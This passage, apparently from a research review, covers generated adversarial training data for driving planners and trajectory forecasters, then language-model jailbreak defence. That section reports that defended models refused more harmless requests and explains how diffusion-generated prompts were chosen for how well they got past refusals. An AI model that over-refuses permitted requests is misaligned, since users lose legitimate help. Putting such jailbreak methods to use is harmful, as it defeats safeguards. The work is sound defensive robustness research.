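Bahari and colleagues use physics to limit the car's speed in bends. A car can take a bend of radius R at no more than √(μgR), where μ is the friction coefficient (they use 0.7) and g is gravitational acceleration, so the limit for a 30-metre radius is about 14 m/s. If the recorded car was faster than the limit for the sharpest bend in the scene, they slow it down. A simple rule-based model that follows the lane stayed on the road in almost every scene with a bent road, so the roads were drivable.

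Mei and colleagues train the generator to prefer scenes that are dangerous but avoidable, using a rule-based expert driver to help sort generated scenes into better and worse ones. A second model predicts how well the current agent would do in each scene, so that training can concentrate on scenes of the right difficulty. They report that their method needed up to 40.6% fewer training steps than the methods they compared it with and led to fewer collisions in both normal and adversarial traffic.

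### Results of training on the scenes

Rempe and colleagues used STRIVE's scenes to tune a rule-based planner rather than to train a neural network. They chose the planner's settings, such as its top speed, by trying many combinations. Settings chosen on ordinary scenes alone led to collisions in 4.6% of ordinary test scenes and 68.6% of difficult ones. Adding difficult scenes to the tuning data reduced collisions to 51.4% in difficult scenes but raised them to 6.0% in ordinary ones. The remaining collisions in difficult scenes were also faster, averaging 13.9 m/s instead of 10.5.

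They fixed most of this by giving the planner a second group of settings for emergencies and a small learned model to decide when to use it. The collision rate was then 54.3% in difficult scenes and back to 4.6% in ordinary ones. A single group of settings had been a compromise between the two kinds of traffic. DAJAT also used separate parameters to address a similar conflict between simple and complex images.

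Bahari and colleagues trained LaneGCN for ten more epochs on both the original scenes and scenes with bent roads. The share of bent scenes with an off-road forecast fell from 66% to 46%, while the average error on the original scenes stayed at 1.35 metres. The benefit was smallest for the gentlest bends, where the share fell from 8% to 7%. Training and testing used the same three kinds of bend, so it isn't clear how much the model improved on other unusual roads.

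CAT gives the most informative comparison because Zhang, Li and colleagues trained the same kind of agent in four ways. They trained on 400 scenes from the Waymo data and tested on 100. For the attacked scenes, they ran CAT's generator again against each trained agent.

| Training scenes | Crashes, recorded traffic | Crashes, attacked scenes | Route completed, recorded traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
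| Recorded traffic only | 19.89% | 43.33% | 72.91% |
| Attacks from hand-written rules | 15.61% | 30.31% | 62.42% |
| Generated attacks, fixed before training | 17.15% | 36.96% | 68.89% |
| Generated attacks, updated during training | 13.43% | 28.15% | 72.47% |

Updating the attacks as the agent learned lowered the crash rate in attacked scenes by almost nine percentage points compared with fixed attacks. This is practical only because the generator is fast. Zhang, Li and colleagues measured about 3 seconds per scene for CAT and two and a half minutes for STRIVE. Training on the rule-based attacks also prevented many crashes, but the agent completed ten percentage points less of its route, which suggests it had simply become overcautious.

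A fixed set of generated pictures was enough in the image experiments because PGD supplied fresh attacks, but CAT uses the generated scenes themselves as the attacks, so a fixed set goes out of date.

CAT's test is stronger than STRIVE's because it adapts to each agent, while STRIVE's difficult scenes came from a search against the original planner. But CAT's test uses the same generator as its training, which chooses among 32 possible futures for one car, so a different kind of attack could cause more crashes. The trained agent still crashed in more than a quarter of the attacked scenes.

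Later work extended this approach. *Adv-BMT* (2025) adds generated dangerous traffic to Waymo scenes and trains a reinforcement-learning agent on them. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) keeps improving the attacker along with the driving agent. *Generating Traffic Scenarios via In-Context Learning to Learn Better Motion Planner* (2024) reports that planners trained with scripted simulator scenes clearly outperformed those trained only on real data.

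The benefit can depend on how researchers measure it. In *CriticalScenes*, Theocharous, Caesar and Zhang (2026) turned recorded drives into photorealistic near-collisions, each with an evasive manoeuvre to learn from, and trained two planners on them. One planner, UniAD, improved a lot when its planned paths were compared with the correct ones, but only modestly when it drove in a simulator. Robust ADE also measures how far forecast paths are from the correct ones, so a large fall in it may likewise bring a much smaller gain in safety.

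### Small perturbations and rare scenes

Handling rare scenes well is different from the robustness measured in RobustTraj. There, an attack moves a car's recorded positions by up to 1 metre, and the forecast should barely change. In a rare scene, the opposing car can depart from the recording by any amount, and the right response changes with it. An agent that brakes well for a sudden cut-in could still respond wrongly to a small wobble in another car's path.

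None of the training results above measures accuracy under a bounded attack. RobustTraj was tested against bounded attacks, but its added scenes come from small shifts, not a learned generator. *AA-SGAN* (2024) uses a learned network to make computer-generated pedestrian paths more lifelike and varied, but its goal is better forecasts of ordinary walking. The word "adversarially" in its full title refers to how the networks train against each other, not to attacks. Schumann and colleagues wrote in 2026 that work on effective defences for trajectory forecasting "remains limited".

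The missing experiment looks feasible. STRIVE generates only futures and leaves the past as recorded, but the first two seconds of a generated scene could serve as the forecaster's input and the rest as the correct prediction. This would also avoid RobustTraj's problem of finding a future for each altered past. Researchers could train on a very large number of such scenes with a 1-metre attack and compare the result with the same training on recordings alone.

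The final test would need attacks designed for the trained model itself. *STEP* found that in direct attacks on the forecasting model ADAPT, larger perturbations generally made its forecasts worse. Perturbations designed for other models hardly affected ADAPT, and some improved its forecasts. A defence tested only with attacks designed for other models could therefore look far stronger than it is.

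### Generated prompts for language models

Developers train large language models to refuse harmful requests, but a reworded request sometimes gets past the refusal. Adversarial training for these models usually perturbs the embeddings, which are the numbers that represent the words, and teaches the model to refuse anyway. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) argue in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* that this makes a model robust only to prompts similar to the few in its training set. They cite Schmidt and colleagues on how much data robustness needs, and Wang and colleagues' image experiments as a successful use of generated data.

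Hu and colleagues' method, Distributional Adversarial Training, takes extra prompts from a diffusion language model. Most language models write from left to right, but this kind can fill in any missing part of a text, so it can produce many different prompts that fit the same response. Hu and colleagues generated 1,000 candidates for each of 100 kinds of harmful request and kept the 16 of each kind that worked best against the model they wanted to protect. They then trained that model on these 1,600 prompts with perturbed embeddings. A further penalty kept the model's answers to harmless conversation close to the original ones.

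The table shows how often attacks succeeded against the language model Llama3-8B on 100 harmful requests from a separate benchmark. One of the five attacks takes its prompts from a diffusion model, the same way the training method does. In the last column, a request counts as broken if any of the five attacks succeeded.

| Training | Diffusion-based attack | Range for the other four attacks | Any attack |
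|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 98% | 30–99% | 100% |
| Original prompts, perturbed | 88% | 0–13% | 88% |
| Generated prompts, not perturbed | 23% | 4–88% | 88% |
| Generated prompts, perturbed | 32% | 0–8% | 36% |

Generated prompts without perturbation left the model vulnerable to one of the other attacks, so it needed both. Similarly, Carmon and colleagues had found that extra photographs without adversarial training gave no robustness.

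Nearly all of the improvement over the original prompts is against the diffusion-based attack. The other four attacks already rarely succeeded, and the success rate of one rose slightly, from 4% to 8%. The model had learned to resist the kind of prompt it trained on, although the test requests came from a different benchmark. An attack that produces varied prompts by another method would be a more independent test.

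The training also made the model refuse more harmless requests. On a test of harmless requests that look dangerous, Llama3-8B's score fell from 66.0% to 46.4%, the same as after training on the original prompts. With the larger Qwen2.5-14B, at least one attack succeeded on 18% of requests, compared with 93% after training on the original prompts. But its score on harmless requests was also lower, at 46.4% instead of 54.4%, so some of that gain may come from refusing more often.

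### High- and low-likelihood prompts

Hu and colleagues also tested whether the quality of the generated prompts affects robustness. They trained one model on the 16 best of every 1,000 candidates and another on the 16 worst. Robustness was 78% with the best and 39% with the worst. Training on only the best prompt for each kind of request gave 46%, which was still higher than training on the 16 worst.

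Robustness here is 100% minus the success rate of the diffusion-based attack, so 78% means that the attack failed for 78 of the 100 requests. The 78% and 39% are for models that answer about the same share of harmless requests. Without that condition the comparison would mean little, because a model that refuses everything is perfectly robust. (In the main results, the model trained on 16 prompts per request scores 68%, perhaps because those figures have no such adjustment.)

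Hu and colleagues call the two groups high-likelihood and low-likelihood, referring to the likelihood of a harmful answer. A prompt ranks high if the model under attack gives a harmful answer and low if the model refuses, however natural the prompt is. The ranking is therefore closer to Li and Spratling's hardness than to realism. Hu and colleagues conclude that a generator has to capture natural harmful prompts faithfully, but this experiment shows only that effective prompts make better training data than ineffective ones.

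Their theory does concern realism. If the loss never exceeds M, and the generator's prompts differ from real ones by an average of ε in total variation (the largest difference in probability that the two distributions give to any set of prompts), then

|average loss under attack on real prompts − average loss under attack on generated prompts| ≤ 2Mε

This resembles the matching-distribution condition for images. The guarantee applies to the generator's full output, but training keeps only 16 of every 1,000 prompts. The selected prompts no longer follow the generator's distribution, so the guarantee doesn't cover the models that Hu and colleagues trained.

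The blurry Gaussian images offer a partial comparison. They raised robust accuracy by less than one percentage point, while good diffusion images raised it by more than six. Poor prompts also seem to have helped, since training on the original prompts alone gave only 12% robustness against the same attack in the main results, but good prompts helped much more.

The blurs were weak samples because they don't resemble the real data, whereas the low-ranked prompts may be ordinary and merely fail to mislead the model. The image percentages count correct labels within a fixed perturbation budget, while the text percentages measure resistance to one type of attack. The 39-point difference between good and poor prompts therefore doesn't mean that sample quality matters more for text than for images.
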